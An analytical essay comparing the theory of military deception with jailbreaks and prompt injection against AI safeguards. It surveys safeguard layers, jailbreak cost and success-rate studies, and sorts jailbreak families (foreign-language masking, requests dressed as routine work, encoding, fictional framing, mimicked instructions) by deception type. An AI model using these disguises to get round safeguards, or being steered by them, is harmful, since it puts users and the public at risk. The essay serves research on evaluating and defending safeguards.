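# What the Theory of Military Deception Predicts About Attacks on AI Safeguards

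## What is military deception, and in what sense can an AI safeguard be deceived?

Military deception is the practice of misleading an enemy so that the enemy acts in a way that helps the deceiver. Writing on it goes back at least to Sun Tzu, about 2,500 years ago, but a theory of how it works is recent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, a small group of mostly American researchers, among them Barton Whaley, Richards Heuer, Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, began to compare famous ruses instead of retelling them one by one, to learn when deception works and what protects against it.

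AI developers face a problem that looks similar. They build their systems to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and some users try to trick the systems into helping anyway. These users often hide what they want and show something false in its place, which are the two parts of every deception in Whaley's theory. Little published work connects the two fields, so it is an open question whether the theory of military deception can predict anything about attacks on AI safeguards.

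### What counts as deception

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". They start from cover, the military word for secret-keeping and camouflage. Lying includes cover, but a liar also draws the victim's attention towards something false and often arranges the surroundings to make it look true. Deception includes lying but also depends on the audience's reaction, so a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone.

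The definition of deception also includes the advantage the deceiver gains. A deceiver has three goals, each depending on the one before: to shape what the target (a person, organisation or system) believes, to influence what the target does, and to benefit from it. Fortitude South, the Allied plan that supported the Normandy landings of June 1944, met all three. The Allies used simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, agents' reports, rumours and bombing to make Normandy look like the prelude to a larger landing at Pas de Calais. The Germans largely believed it and kept powerful forces around Calais for six weeks after D-Day, so the Allies in Normandy did not have to fight them. Daniel and colleagues note that people often call a deception successful once the target believes the story. They think the benefit to the deceiver is the proper measure, though they admit that historians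 can seldom separate the effect of a ruse from that of troop numbers, weapons or generalship.

Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they aim to produce. A misleading, or M-type, deception makes the target certain of one wrong belief. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain, and it played on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. An ambiguity, or A-type, deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so that it delays or spreads its forces thin. In 1943 the British threatened several places in the Mediterranean besides Sicily, then twice pretended to postpone invasions they never meant to launch. Real cases fall somewhere between the two types. Daniel and colleagues estimate that on the eve of D-Day, Fortitude South was about three quarters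 of the way from pure A-type to pure M-type, since the German generals still guarded other stretches of the coast.

### The target as a chain

In this theory, the target is rarely one person. A state's intelligence organisation stands between the deceiver and the leaders whose decisions the deceiver wants to change. Channel monitors collect information, and analysts put it together and judge what it means. Gatekeepers in the agencies and command staffs choose what to pass on, and decision-makers act on what reaches them.

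The deceiver reaches this chain through channels, which are any routes that carry information to the target, such as a newspaper, a reconnaissance satellite, a diplomat or a spy. Each piece of information a channel carries is a signal, and the deceiver hopes the target will assemble the signals into the intended story. Daniel and colleagues give the example of an expected amphibious attack. A news item places the general who should lead it somewhere else, radio traffic is thin, and a photograph shows ships unloading cargo when they should be loading it. Each signal is small, but together they suggest that no attack is near.

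A deceiver's signal may get garbled in the channel or never arrive, and even if it arrives intact, the target's analysts may misread it or throw it out. Daniel and colleagues still conclude that deceptions usually succeed, because the target is searching eagerly for signs of the enemy's intentions and the deceiver is just as eager to supply them. Whaley's counts of battles also suggest that deceptions usually succeed. The deceiver can also adjust the deception using feedback, which is whatever the deceiver learns about how the target is reacting. But a target that notices the deceiver watching can send false signals back along the same route.

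### How developers protect an AI system

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. A system on sale in 2026 usually has several. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or not. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also describes monitors that read a model's written reasoning before it answers. In account review, staff or automated tools examine a customer's activity across many conversations and can close the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists four layers: alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends), sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*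 (2026), the monitoring now covers most uses of OpenAI's models, inside and outside the company.

Developers also limit who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations must apply to use it. A blocked request does not always end in a refusal. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the requests were harmless. Refusing a harmless request outright is called over-refusal, and tightening a safeguard risks more of it.

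A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given kind, while an ordinary one may work only once. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines the term more broadly, to include changing a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or disabling its safety mechanisms. An attacker who edits the weights deceives nobody, so the theory of deception does not apply to that part of MITRE's definition.

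In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model treats them as coming from its user. The user is a victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the deceiver. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes prompt injections as malicious inputs that change the original intent of a prompt.

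The table sets these parts beside the military chain. The pairing is an inference and comes from neither literature.

| Military chain | Its work | Nearest part of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Channel monitors | Collect information | Input classifier, which screens each request |
| Analysts | Judge what the information means | The model, which interprets the request and answers or refuses |
| Gatekeepers | Choose what goes up to the leaders | Output classifier, which passes or stops the answer |
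| Decision-makers | Act on what reaches them | Staff who review accounts and grant access |

The bottom row fits worst. No person in the general's role weighs each request, and the answers have usually gone out by the time a person reviews an account, so for most purposes the model is both analyst and commander. The gatekeepers also act at different stages. A military gatekeeper filters reports before the commander decides, whereas an output classifier checks an answer the model has already written, so an attacker may have to disguise the answer as well as the request.

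Deceivers also differ in how much of the target's information they control. Daniel and colleagues compare the military deceiver to a playwright who cannot choose all the actors or write all the lines, because the enemy has other sources of information. A person chatting with a model writes nearly everything the model reads about that person's purposes. If the military theory is right that the target's other sources make deception hard, jailbreaking should be easier than wartime deception. Prompt injection is closer to the wartime case, since the attacker usually controls only one of several documents the model reads.

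The three goals apply more easily to AI safeguards. The attacker wants the system to process a harmful request as a harmless one, then to answer it, and then to get some use out of the answer. AI researchers mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated grader judges to have obtained the forbidden help. This measures the second goal. A model can comply and still give a wrong or useless answer. When that happens, a grader that counts only compliance will record a success too early, which is the mistake Daniel and colleagues saw in military history.

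### The assumption behind the comparison

This all assumes that a model or a classifier can hold a false belief, or at least something close enough. The people who built the theory were concerned with human targets, and traced vulnerability to the biases of individuals and the habits of organisations. Daniel and Herbig belonged to a group that began meeting at the US Naval Postgraduate School in January 1979, along with the CIA veteran Heuer, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, and specialists in organisations, communications and game theory. The CIA paid for their report, as it did for much of the research of that period. Heuer's essay gave most weight to preconceptions, the beliefs a target holds before the deceiver acts, and argued that a ruse built on them is very hard to escape, even for a victim who suspects one. Three decades later, *Deception* (Monroe, 2012), a thesis by a US Army master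 sergeant at the same school, compiled the scattered literature into a handbook and again drew on cognitive psychology.

Computer security took up the theory early. Yuill, Feer and two colleagues, including Whaley's co-author Bowyer Bell, wrote *Deception for Computer Security Defense* (2004) for the US Defense Department. They wanted to fool hackers, and most later work has had the same aim, for instance with honeypots, decoy machines that lure intruders. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker deceives the defence. This work also focused on the human mind. *Psychological Vulnerabilities to Deception, for Use in Computer Security*, by Yuill, Denning and Feer, attributes vulnerability to deception to human nature and the basic limits of the mind. In *Deception for the Cyber Defender*, Cross, Raymond and Conti (2015) proposed deceiving the code attackers run as well as the attackers themselves.

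In *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*, Grant and Henderson (2025) define deception in a way meant to include non-human targets: it induces "erroneous sensemaking" and then behaviour that the deceiver exploits. But they also describe deception as working on attention, expectation and emotion, which are human faculties, and leave it to philosophers to decide whether software has any of them. None of the seven theories they examined met their standard for use across physical and computer operations. They also repeat a warning from several earlier writers that analogies from the physical world can mislead in computer networks, where an attacker can copy a weapon instantly, a destroyed target can return to operation, and events move too fast for any commander to keep up.

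That warning applies quite strongly to AI systems. A general remembers a ruse that fooled him, but to a model with no record of earlier conversations, the same trick is new each time, and an attacker can try it thousands of times in parallel. One of the listed differences is reversed for AI systems. Attackers in computer networks often cannot tell whether an attack has worked, but a jailbreaker can read the model's answer within seconds.

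In a narrow sense, a classifier has something like an analyst's expectations, whether or not it has a mind or beliefs. In training, it learns that texts with certain features tended to be labelled "harmful" and texts with other features did not, so an input that looks like a harmless request will tend to be labelled harmless. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so it is a reasonable guess that some of what they learn resembles human expectations in content too. Some failures do look like human credulity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation among Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses.

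Parts of the theory hardly depend on psychology. Its claims about channels, feedback and the order of checks concern how information moves, so they could hold for a machine as well as for a general staff. The comparison would fail if most successful attacks involved no false story. An input can change a classifier's label through a statistical quirk that means nothing to a human reader, and a theory about plausible falsehoods cannot explain why that works. The comparison would also fail, though less severely, if making a false story more plausible did not make the attack more likely to succeed.

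### How well safeguards held in late 2026

The cost of finding a jailbreak varies greatly between models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a test of four leading models under identical conditions. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and they estimated what an attacker would spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, they estimated $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked in cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

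That last figure applies to only one method of search, which was deliberately not the hardest available, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave. It left out attackers who study each refusal, adjust and try again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose experts do work that way, had by December 2025 found weaknesses in every system it had tested, but the effort needed to find them was rising fast. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a forty-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, and Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over a similar period. Davies also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance. The gains came from engineering work on the safeguards.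 In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government moved to restrict it over a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* records that the restrictions ended on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a known attack and gives little guidance about new ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The company had set its classifiers with a wider margin and accepted that they would still block some harmless work.

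The record on prompt injection is more mixed. Simula reads the documentation for Mythos 5 as showing weaker resistance than before, while Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports the best result so far on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Both can be right, because the same card places Mythos 5 behind one earlier model and ahead of another on coding and computer-use safety tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to injection then improved in version 5.1.

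The most recent outside test, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), also gives a rare view of the layers separately, because the biosecurity group tested OpenAI's newest flagship with different safeguards switched on. An early variant without the biological classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused more readily in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused them all throughout the assessment, so a customer would never have seen the gap in the refusal training.

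## How often did military deception work, and can the figures be trusted?

Most of the numbers in the literature on military deception come from one collection of battles, which Barton Whaley assembled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s and later expanded. By 1980, when the CIA used it for a report called *Deception Maxims*, it held 232 engagements fought between 1914 and 1973. Whaley had coded each one for deception, surprise and other attributes, so an analyst could count how often they occurred together.

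In that report, surprise followed in 129 of the 138 engagements with deception (93%) and in 27 of the 86 without it (31%). These groups total 224 engagements, so the comparison leaves out eight. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites a similar figure from Whaley's earlier set of 68 strategic cases, where deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried. Heuer saw this as confirming what laboratory psychology had led him to expect.

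Whaley made larger claims in April 1972, when he presented his results at a seminar of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* summarised them. Of 50 battles with intense surprise, the attacker lost one and far exceeded its objectives in 17. Of 50 battles without surprise, the attacker lost 30 and far exceeded expectations in one. The average casualty ratio favoured the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and by 1.7 to 1 without. Whaley also said that deception made surprise eight times as likely. The percentages in *Deception Maxims* imply a factor of three, which suggests that the exact numbers depend on the counting method.

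### How Whaley built the lists

The original study, Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), covers 168 battles from sixteen wars, in three lists. One is meant to include every strategic case Whaley could find, where surprise or deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. Another contains selected tactical examples. The third contains battles he knew had involved neither surprise nor deception, which he included for comparison.

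| List | Battles | Deception and surprise | Deception only | Surprise only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic inventory | 68 | 50 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Tactical examples | 47 | 25 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Comparison battles | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 |

The zeros follow from the way Whaley defined the lists. A strategic operation with neither surprise nor deception could not enter the inventory, so all 11 of its battles without deception ended in surprise. Of the 57 battles with deception, 50 (88%) ended in surprise. Heuer's 91% is slightly higher, perhaps because success was counted differently. The inventory alone would suggest that deception makes surprise less likely.

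The low rate of surprise without deception therefore depends on how many comparison battles Whaley chose to include. Pooling all three lists gives surprise in 88% of battles with deception and 36% of battles without it. If he had picked 20 comparison battles, the 36% would have been 60%, and with 200 it would have been 13%. The 31% in *Deception Maxims* comes from a larger version of the same collection, and nothing suggests that anyone drew the added battles at random.

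The tactical list has the same weakness. It is a convenience sample of cases that Whaley came across and found useful, out of a much larger number of small actions. The strategic inventory is better because he tried to make it complete and thought he nearly had. But its 68 cases are not all independent. Forty date from the 1940s, when the same few staffs were deceiving the same few enemies, and Germany's attack in the west on 10 May 1940 counts as three cases, one each for the Netherlands, Belgium and France.

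### How he found the deceptions

Only six of the cases were already labeled "deception" when Whaley came across them, and he had to find the rest. About halfway through the research he settled on a rule of thumb, which he gives in the introduction to the 2007 reprint: "Whenever some source reports surprise, look closely for deception". Faint hints were enough to start a search, though he then looked for confirmation in independent sources. He also treated very uneven casualties, or results far better or worse than expected, as clues to possible deception.

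This method is sensible for finding hidden ruses but poor for estimating how often they work. Whaley searched hardest where surprise had occurred, so he was more likely to miss deceptions that surprised nobody. The link between deception and lopsided casualties also comes partly from his method, since lopsided casualties were one of his reasons to look for deception.

He also used only open sources, shortly before the British and American governments began to release their wartime deception files. He was rather proud of this, because it showed that an analyst without secret papers could detect a ruse. But a ruse that the enemy never noticed, or noticed and ignored, leaves little trace outside the deceiver's files.

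Whaley's inventory leaves out some failed deceptions because it is organised around military operations, and a plan that leads to no battle usually has no place in it. *Deception Maxims* acknowledges this in a footnote and gives the example of Cockade, an Allied plan of 1943 that failed to convince the Germans that an invasion was coming. The inventory has no case for Cockade, but it does include Hitler's pretence that he still meant to invade Britain, which also led to no battle but succeeded in keeping the British worried for more than a year after he had called the invasion off.

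Heuer describes this kind of bias in the article that cites the 91% figure. He explains that people overestimate how common deception is because successful deceptions stick in the memory and attract historians, while operations without deception do neither. He does not apply the point to Whaley's success rate, although it fits there too.

Daniel and colleagues found that deceptions usually succeed, even though many accidents can spoil them. The eagerness of both sides may partly explain this, but the record may also be missing many of the spoiled attempts, which would produce the same pattern.

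### Surprise and victory

Even a perfect count of surprises would not show whether deception wins battles. In the strategic inventory, 71% of attackers who used deception won a clear victory, as did five of the eight (63%) who achieved surprise without deception. In the comparison battles, where attackers had neither, 24% won a clear victory. Eight cases are too few to be strong evidence, but they suggest that surprise accounts for most of the advantage, whether or not it comes from deception.

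Some of the success attributed to surprise may have had other causes. A commander who takes the trouble to plan a deception probably also trains his troops well, chooses his ground carefully and has time to prepare. Roger Hesketh, a British officer who worked on the Fortitude deception and wrote its history, warned against crediting deception with what force had achieved.

*Piercing the Veil of Darkness?* (Regens and Vandepeer, 2023) describes deception as central to Henry V's victory at Agincourt in 1415. In this account, Henry provoked the French cavalry into charging down a narrow, waterlogged field between two woods, where the heavily armoured French got stuck in the mud and English archers killed them. The provocation may count as a ruse, but the mud and the archers also contributed greatly to the victory. A researcher coding the battle would have to mark deception as present or absent,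 and marking it present would give deception a share of the credit for the whole victory.

Regens and Vandepeer also point out that a fooled adversary can still decide not to do what the deceiver wants. Whaley mainly measured surprise, which shows only that the victim failed to predict an attack.

### A random sample

A better method is to choose the battles first and then look for deception. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus*, published in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, did this with a random sample of 40 historical battles. It found deception in 30 to 53% of operations. Earlier estimates were above 80%.

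The old figure is what one would expect from lists like Whaley's. Deception appears in 57 of the 68 battles in his strategic inventory, or 84%, but the inventory includes only battles that involved deception or surprise. The similar number in the seminar figures, 82%, is the share of strategic surprises in which deception was a main cause or a significant factor. Neither number is the share of all military operations that involved deception.

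Forty battles is a small sample, and chance could move a percentage in this range by about 15 points either way. Even so, the top of Skeffington's range is well below 80%. The result covers only how often commanders used deception, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that deception usually worked. It does make the older literature look less reliable, since a method that exaggerates how common deception was may also exaggerate how well it worked. A random sample also coded for surprise and outcome would be more useful than another hundred hand-picked battles, though it would still miss plans like Cockade.

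### The same problem in tests of AI safeguards

AI researchers have an advantage over historians, because a computer can record every attempt, including the failures. Published attack success rates still have much the same selection bias, because researchers have good reason to publish attacks that work and little reason to write up those that fail. The average success rate of published attacks is therefore a poor estimate of how often a randomly chosen attack would work.

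Researchers also choose the harmful requests on which they test an attack. The same attack on the same model will have a higher success rate if the set includes many mild requests that the model would nearly have answered anyway than if it consists of detailed technical questions that several safeguards cover. Whaley's result likewise depended on which battles he chose for comparison, and that choice changed it by tens of percentage points.

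The number of attempts matters at least as much. Suppose an attack works once in every hundred tries. A researcher who counts each attempt separately will report a success rate of 1%. Another, who makes a hundred independent attempts at each request and counts a success if any of them works, will report about 63%. Both figures are correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid for reasons like this, and that a higher rate often doesn't show that one system is less safe, or one attack stronger, than another.

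Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. A grader, often another language model, reads the answer and decides whether the attacker got the forbidden help. But it is hard to judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and testing them would be unsafe. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for instance in mathematics. They then used existing jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusal to do mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, so a grader that looked only for compliance would have counted wrong answers as successes.

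The loss varied a good deal between jailbreaks, so no single correction would turn published success rates into rates of useful help. It is also uncertain how far a result on school mathematics applies to other requests, such as a question about a pathogen. The experiment does show that the gap Daniel and colleagues described between changing a target's behavior and benefiting from it can be very large in AI systems.

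Graders can also make the opposite mistake and miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested models that developers commonly use to judge whether an answer is harmful. Changing only the style of the answers raised a judge's miss rate for harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. A published rate may therefore be too high because the grader accepted useless answers, or too low because it missed harmful ones in an unfamiliar style, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

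Researchers who propose a new defence have the opposite incentive from those who propose an attack. They look good if attacks fail, so they may not try very hard to make them succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of a dozen published defences did far worse against attackers who adapted to them than in their original evaluations. Military history has no close equivalent to this incentive, since few historians have set out to show that a general could not be deceived.

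Some evaluators have moved away from success rates. FAR.AI estimated costs, and the UK AI Security Institute reported hours of expert effort. These measures reflect the number of attempts, which a percentage alone can hide, but they still depend on the choice of requests and on the grader. FAR.AI also reported the two models for which its search found no universal jailbreak, the kind of result that Whaley's method tended to miss.

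### What can carry over to AI

The war data probably do support the claim that attackers who used deception achieved surprise more often than those who did not, but both rates are likely too high. The 93% rate with deception is inflated because failed deceptions are missing from the database. The 31% rate without deception is inflated because ordinary battles with neither deception nor surprise must be far more numerous than the few dozen included. Taking the 31% as given, deception would have made no difference only if the database were missing about 270 failed deceptions, roughly twice the number of deceptions it contains. That many missing failures seems unlikely for major operations in wars that historians have studied so closely, but it is more plausible for small tactical tricks.

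In the summary of his seminar talk, Whaley also says that the more effort went into a deception plan, the greater the surprise. This is some evidence that deception helped cause the surprise, because there would be less reason for the two to rise together if they merely happened to coincide. The objection about good commanders still applies, since they may plan better deceptions and also do everything else better.

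In an essay in Daniel and colleagues' report, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin argued that each strategic deception is a unique event, so a probability calculated from many past cases cannot predict the next one. This is a good argument against applying a rate from invasions to chatbots, but it is too strong as an argument against all counting, since Normandy and Sicily had enough in common for the same British planners to apply lessons from one to the other.

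The units being counted also differ. Each of Whaley's cases is a whole operation, which a staff might prepare for months and could carry out only once. An attempt on an AI safeguard may be a single message that takes seconds to send, or a campaign of many thousands of messages. A safeguard that stopped 99% of single messages would look very strong compared with wartime intelligence services, but it could still fail every day against someone who kept trying.

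Whaley wanted a better test than the historical record, so he proposed running war games in matched sets, with deception in one set and none in the other, and comparing the results. Doing this with human players would have been slow and expensive. With an AI system, a tester can send the same harmful request with and without a false story around it, repeat each version as often as necessary, and count the failures along with the successes. Based on the war data, the version with the story should get through more often, but the test is needed to measure how much more often.

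## Can jailbreaks be sorted by what they hide and what they show?

A tester who wants to compare harmful requests with and without a false story first has to know what kinds of false story there are. Whaley worked on the military version of this question in the summer of 1979 with J. Bowyer Bell, who studied revolutionary movements. A consulting firm with a US government contract had hired them to think about deception, and they found that almost nobody except stage magicians had tried to explain how it works. In *Cheating and Deception* (1991, first published in 1982), Bell and Whaley concluded that there are only six ways to deceive.

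### Six types and nine pairs

Bell and Whaley define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality". An object's characteristics are anything a target could notice about it, such as a ship's outline, speed and engine noise. A deceiver can hide a real object by tampering with its characteristics, or show a false one by supplying the characteristics a real one would have.

Hiding comes in three forms. Masking makes the object blend into its background or disappear. In the Second World War, a rubber coating on the hulls of German U-boats weakened their echo on Allied sonar. Repackaging makes the object look like something else by adding some characteristics and removing others. When China entered the Korean War, it gave each type of unit the name of a smaller one, calling a corps a division and a division a regiment. Dazzling is for an object that the enemy already knows is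 there. The deceiver blurs the object's characteristics or adds competing ones. Navies painted false bow waves on warships, which made observers misjudge the ships' speed.

Showing also has three forms. Mimicking copies something real. Outside Liège in August 1914, six German brigades wore the patches of units from five different corps, and the Belgians mistook 20,000 men for 150,000 and withdrew the infantry protecting the fortress. Inventing creates something that never existed, such as the fictional British officer whose supposed body washed up in Spain during the Second World War with misleading papers meant for the Germans. Decoying offers an alternative that draws attention away from the real thing. It suits a deceiver who cannot hide that something is about to happen. When General Sherman advanced on Atlanta in 1864, the Confederates knew he had to follow a single railway line, but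 he could attack to the left or right of it, and he kept them unsure which side he would choose.

Whaley held that every deception combines a way of hiding with a way of showing, which gives nine possible pairs. The examples in this grid come from Bell and Whaley's book, which usually names only the main type, so matching each example to a pair is an inference.

| | Mimicking | Inventing | Decoying |
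|---|---|---|---|
| **Masking** | An Israeli patrol in 1956 wore Bedouin sandals, so its tracks looked like those of Arab smugglers | Greek soldiers hid inside a wooden horse that the Trojans wanted to keep | Napoleon muzzled the press before a campaign and mounted feint attacks during it |
| **Repackaging** | British Q-boats, warships made to look like worn-out merchant steamers, lured U-boats to the surface | An American officer in the Philippines dressed loyal troops as guerrillas and sent them to the rebel leader as reinforcements | Israel called the opening attack of its 1956 Sinai campaign a reprisal raid |
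| **Dazzling** | Britain built dummies of named battleships in the First World War, so that Germany could not tell which were real | American planners in 1944 sent movement orders to five versions of Patton's Third Army, four of them fictitious | Israeli commanders in Sinai kept several lines of attack open and often chose at the last minute |

The grid rests on the claim that hiding and showing always occur together, but that claim is disputed. Bell and Whaley wrote that showing always involves hiding, but that hiding "almost never involves showing". Pappa and Dirie's *Unlikely Bedfellows?* describes an unpublished 1974 work in which Whaley had taken a different view. His example was a man who buries a bag of gold coins in his yard, which hides his wealth and also shows his neighbours a poor man. If hiding can occur without showing, the typology needs three more boxes, one for each way of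 hiding.

### Whaley's ranking and the missing second judge

Whaley also ranked the types by how well they work. The National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991) gives his order, from most to least effective, as masking, repackaging, dazzling, mimicking, inventing and decoying. Pappa and Dirie, working from his manuscripts, report instead that Bell thought masking and mimicking were the most effective, and that Whaley agreed. According to them, Whaley added that dazzling and decoying were the least effective, because they usually produce only "a mere razzle dazzle effect".

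If the Council's order is a single list, it ranks the weakest form of hiding above the best form of showing, which is hard to reconcile with Whaley's praise of mimicking. The two accounts are consistent if he ranked the types of hiding and the types of showing separately. On that reading, which is an inference, the top left corner of the grid holds the strongest pair and the bottom right corner the weakest. The ranking seems to be based on the two men's judgement of the cases they knew, so it deserves even less weight than the flawed battle counts.

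The National Research Council described Whaley's scheme as the only taxonomy of deception that anyone had tested. Whaley had fitted every trick in an exhaustive list of magic tricks into the nine pairs. But he did the sorting himself, and the Council pointed out that nobody yet knew whether independent judges would sort the tricks the same way. It also doubted that magic was a good model for deception in general, because a magician's audience knows that the magician means to fool it.

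Bell and Whaley's examples suggest that judges would sometimes disagree about how to classify a deception. A dust cloud counts as masking when Mongol horsemen use it to hide their numbers, and as mimicking when a captain uses it to suggest that an army is coming. Bell and Whaley call the dummy battleships mimicking, with elements of decoying and dazzling. In the book's quiz, they say that a woman who smuggled explosives into a prison used repackaging as her means, but that the real category is masking.

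Sorting is difficult partly because the type depends on what the deceiver wants the target to think, so the same dust can belong to two types. A historian with access to the planners' files can find out what they wanted, but someone who has only the text of a jailbreak must guess what the attacker wanted.

The typology spread despite these doubts. Grant and Henderson credit it with shaping modern military doctrine and the training of intelligence officers. Writers on computer security have also used it extensively, although some question whether it suits computer networks.

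### Where the main jailbreak families fall

The next table applies the six types to jailbreaks. The placing is an inference and comes from neither literature.

| Type | Jailbreak family | Reason for placing it here |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Requests in a language the safeguard knows poorly | The request blends in with ordinary foreign-language traffic |
| Repackaging | Harmful requests dressed as routine work | The request keeps its content but takes on the look of a job |
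| Dazzling | Encoded, overlong or cluttered inputs | The safeguard can register that something is there without making out what |
| Mimicking | Imitation of a trusted voice, including prompt injection | The text copies the form of an instruction the model ought to follow |
| Inventing | Fictional settings | The attacker creates a world in which the answer seems to do no harm |
| Decoying | Distraction | A second, more conspicuous task competes with the harmful one |

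Attacks that approach a forbidden subject gradually over many turns don't have their own row in the table because each turn can use any of the six methods.

Bell and Whaley classify all military codes and ciphers as dazzling rather than masking, since an eavesdropper can tell that an important message is passing but cannot read it. An encoded request is also dazzling if the safeguard can recognise that the text is in code, even though the attacker is trying to keep a classifier from seeing the harmful words. A rare language is different, because many people write to AI systems in their own language and using one does not suggest a secret.

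Masking is more limited in jailbreaks than in war. A submarine can stay completely hidden from the enemy, but a jailbreaker gets a useful answer only if the model interprets the request correctly. Masking can therefore work only where the safeguards cover less than the model can interpret. For example, a small classifier may be unable to process a language that the model handles well, or the model may have learned a language in its general training but seen few refusals in it. As developers close these gaps, masking should lose its value, whatever its rank in Whaley's order.

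Some jailbreaks present a harmful request as routine office or laboratory work. The attacker hides the request's purpose by repackaging it, which means removing details that would give it away and adding details that belong to a job. The showing half is mimicking, because the result looks like a kind of request the model often handles. The Q-boat also combined repackaging with mimicking, and it had to keep its guns because the disguise was pointless without them. The request likewise has to keep its harmful content, so a safeguard that judges that content could in principle ignore the disguise.

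Bell and Whaley advise deceivers to use as few characteristics as they can, because each one takes effort. A hat on a stick, for example, is enough to draw enemy fire. A tester could measure how few a disguised request needs by removing its job-like details one at a time and recording when the safeguard starts to refuse. If the safeguard complies mainly because of one detail, it has been relying on something very easy to fake.

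In prompt injection, the ordinary text around the planted instruction hides who wrote it, which is masking. The instruction also imitates something the user might have written, which is mimicking, so the attack combines the two types of deception that Bell and Whaley thought most effective. Their nearest wartime example is from 1944, when the Germans flew captured American B-17 bombers close to American formations to gather intelligence. Just as those bombers differed from the American ones only in their crews, an injected instruction can match a genuine one word for word and differ only in its author. When it does, the model cannot work out who wrote it from the words alone, however carefully it reads them.

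Jailbreaks that use fictional settings are harder to classify. When a user asks for a scene in a novel, neither the user nor the model takes the story for fact, so the story deceives nobody. The user misleads the model by suggesting that the answer will be used only in the story. Judges could reasonably call this either inventing, because the world is made up, or repackaging, because the fiction disguises a real request.

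### Are all jailbreaks deceptions?

Some attacks add a string of characters, found by numerical search, that means nothing to a human reader. The harmful request can appear next to it in plain words, so the attacker hides nothing and tells no story. Dazzling is the closest type of deception, but it describes these attacks poorly.

Such a string is probably not a deception under Daniel and colleagues' definition, which requires a misrepresentation of reality. Bell and Whaley define deception more broadly and include animals, such as a moth whose wing markings look like large eyes and frighten birds away. The markings arose without planning, as mutation produced variants and those that worked on birds' eyesight survived. A computer searching for a string works similarly, trying variants and keeping the ones that change the system's response.

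Even on this wider view, the answer depends on what the string does. If it makes a classifier label a harmful request as harmless, the classifier has misperceived the request, and Bell and Whaley's definition applies. The string might instead make the model comply while the model still registers the request as harmful, in which case the model has misperceived nothing. Researchers might be able to tell these cases apart by examining the model's internal workings.

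Repeated sampling is easier to judge. An attacker who keeps sending the same request, or random variations of it, is relying on chance, not deception. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request many times and then answer it. But repetition can also help a weak deception succeed.

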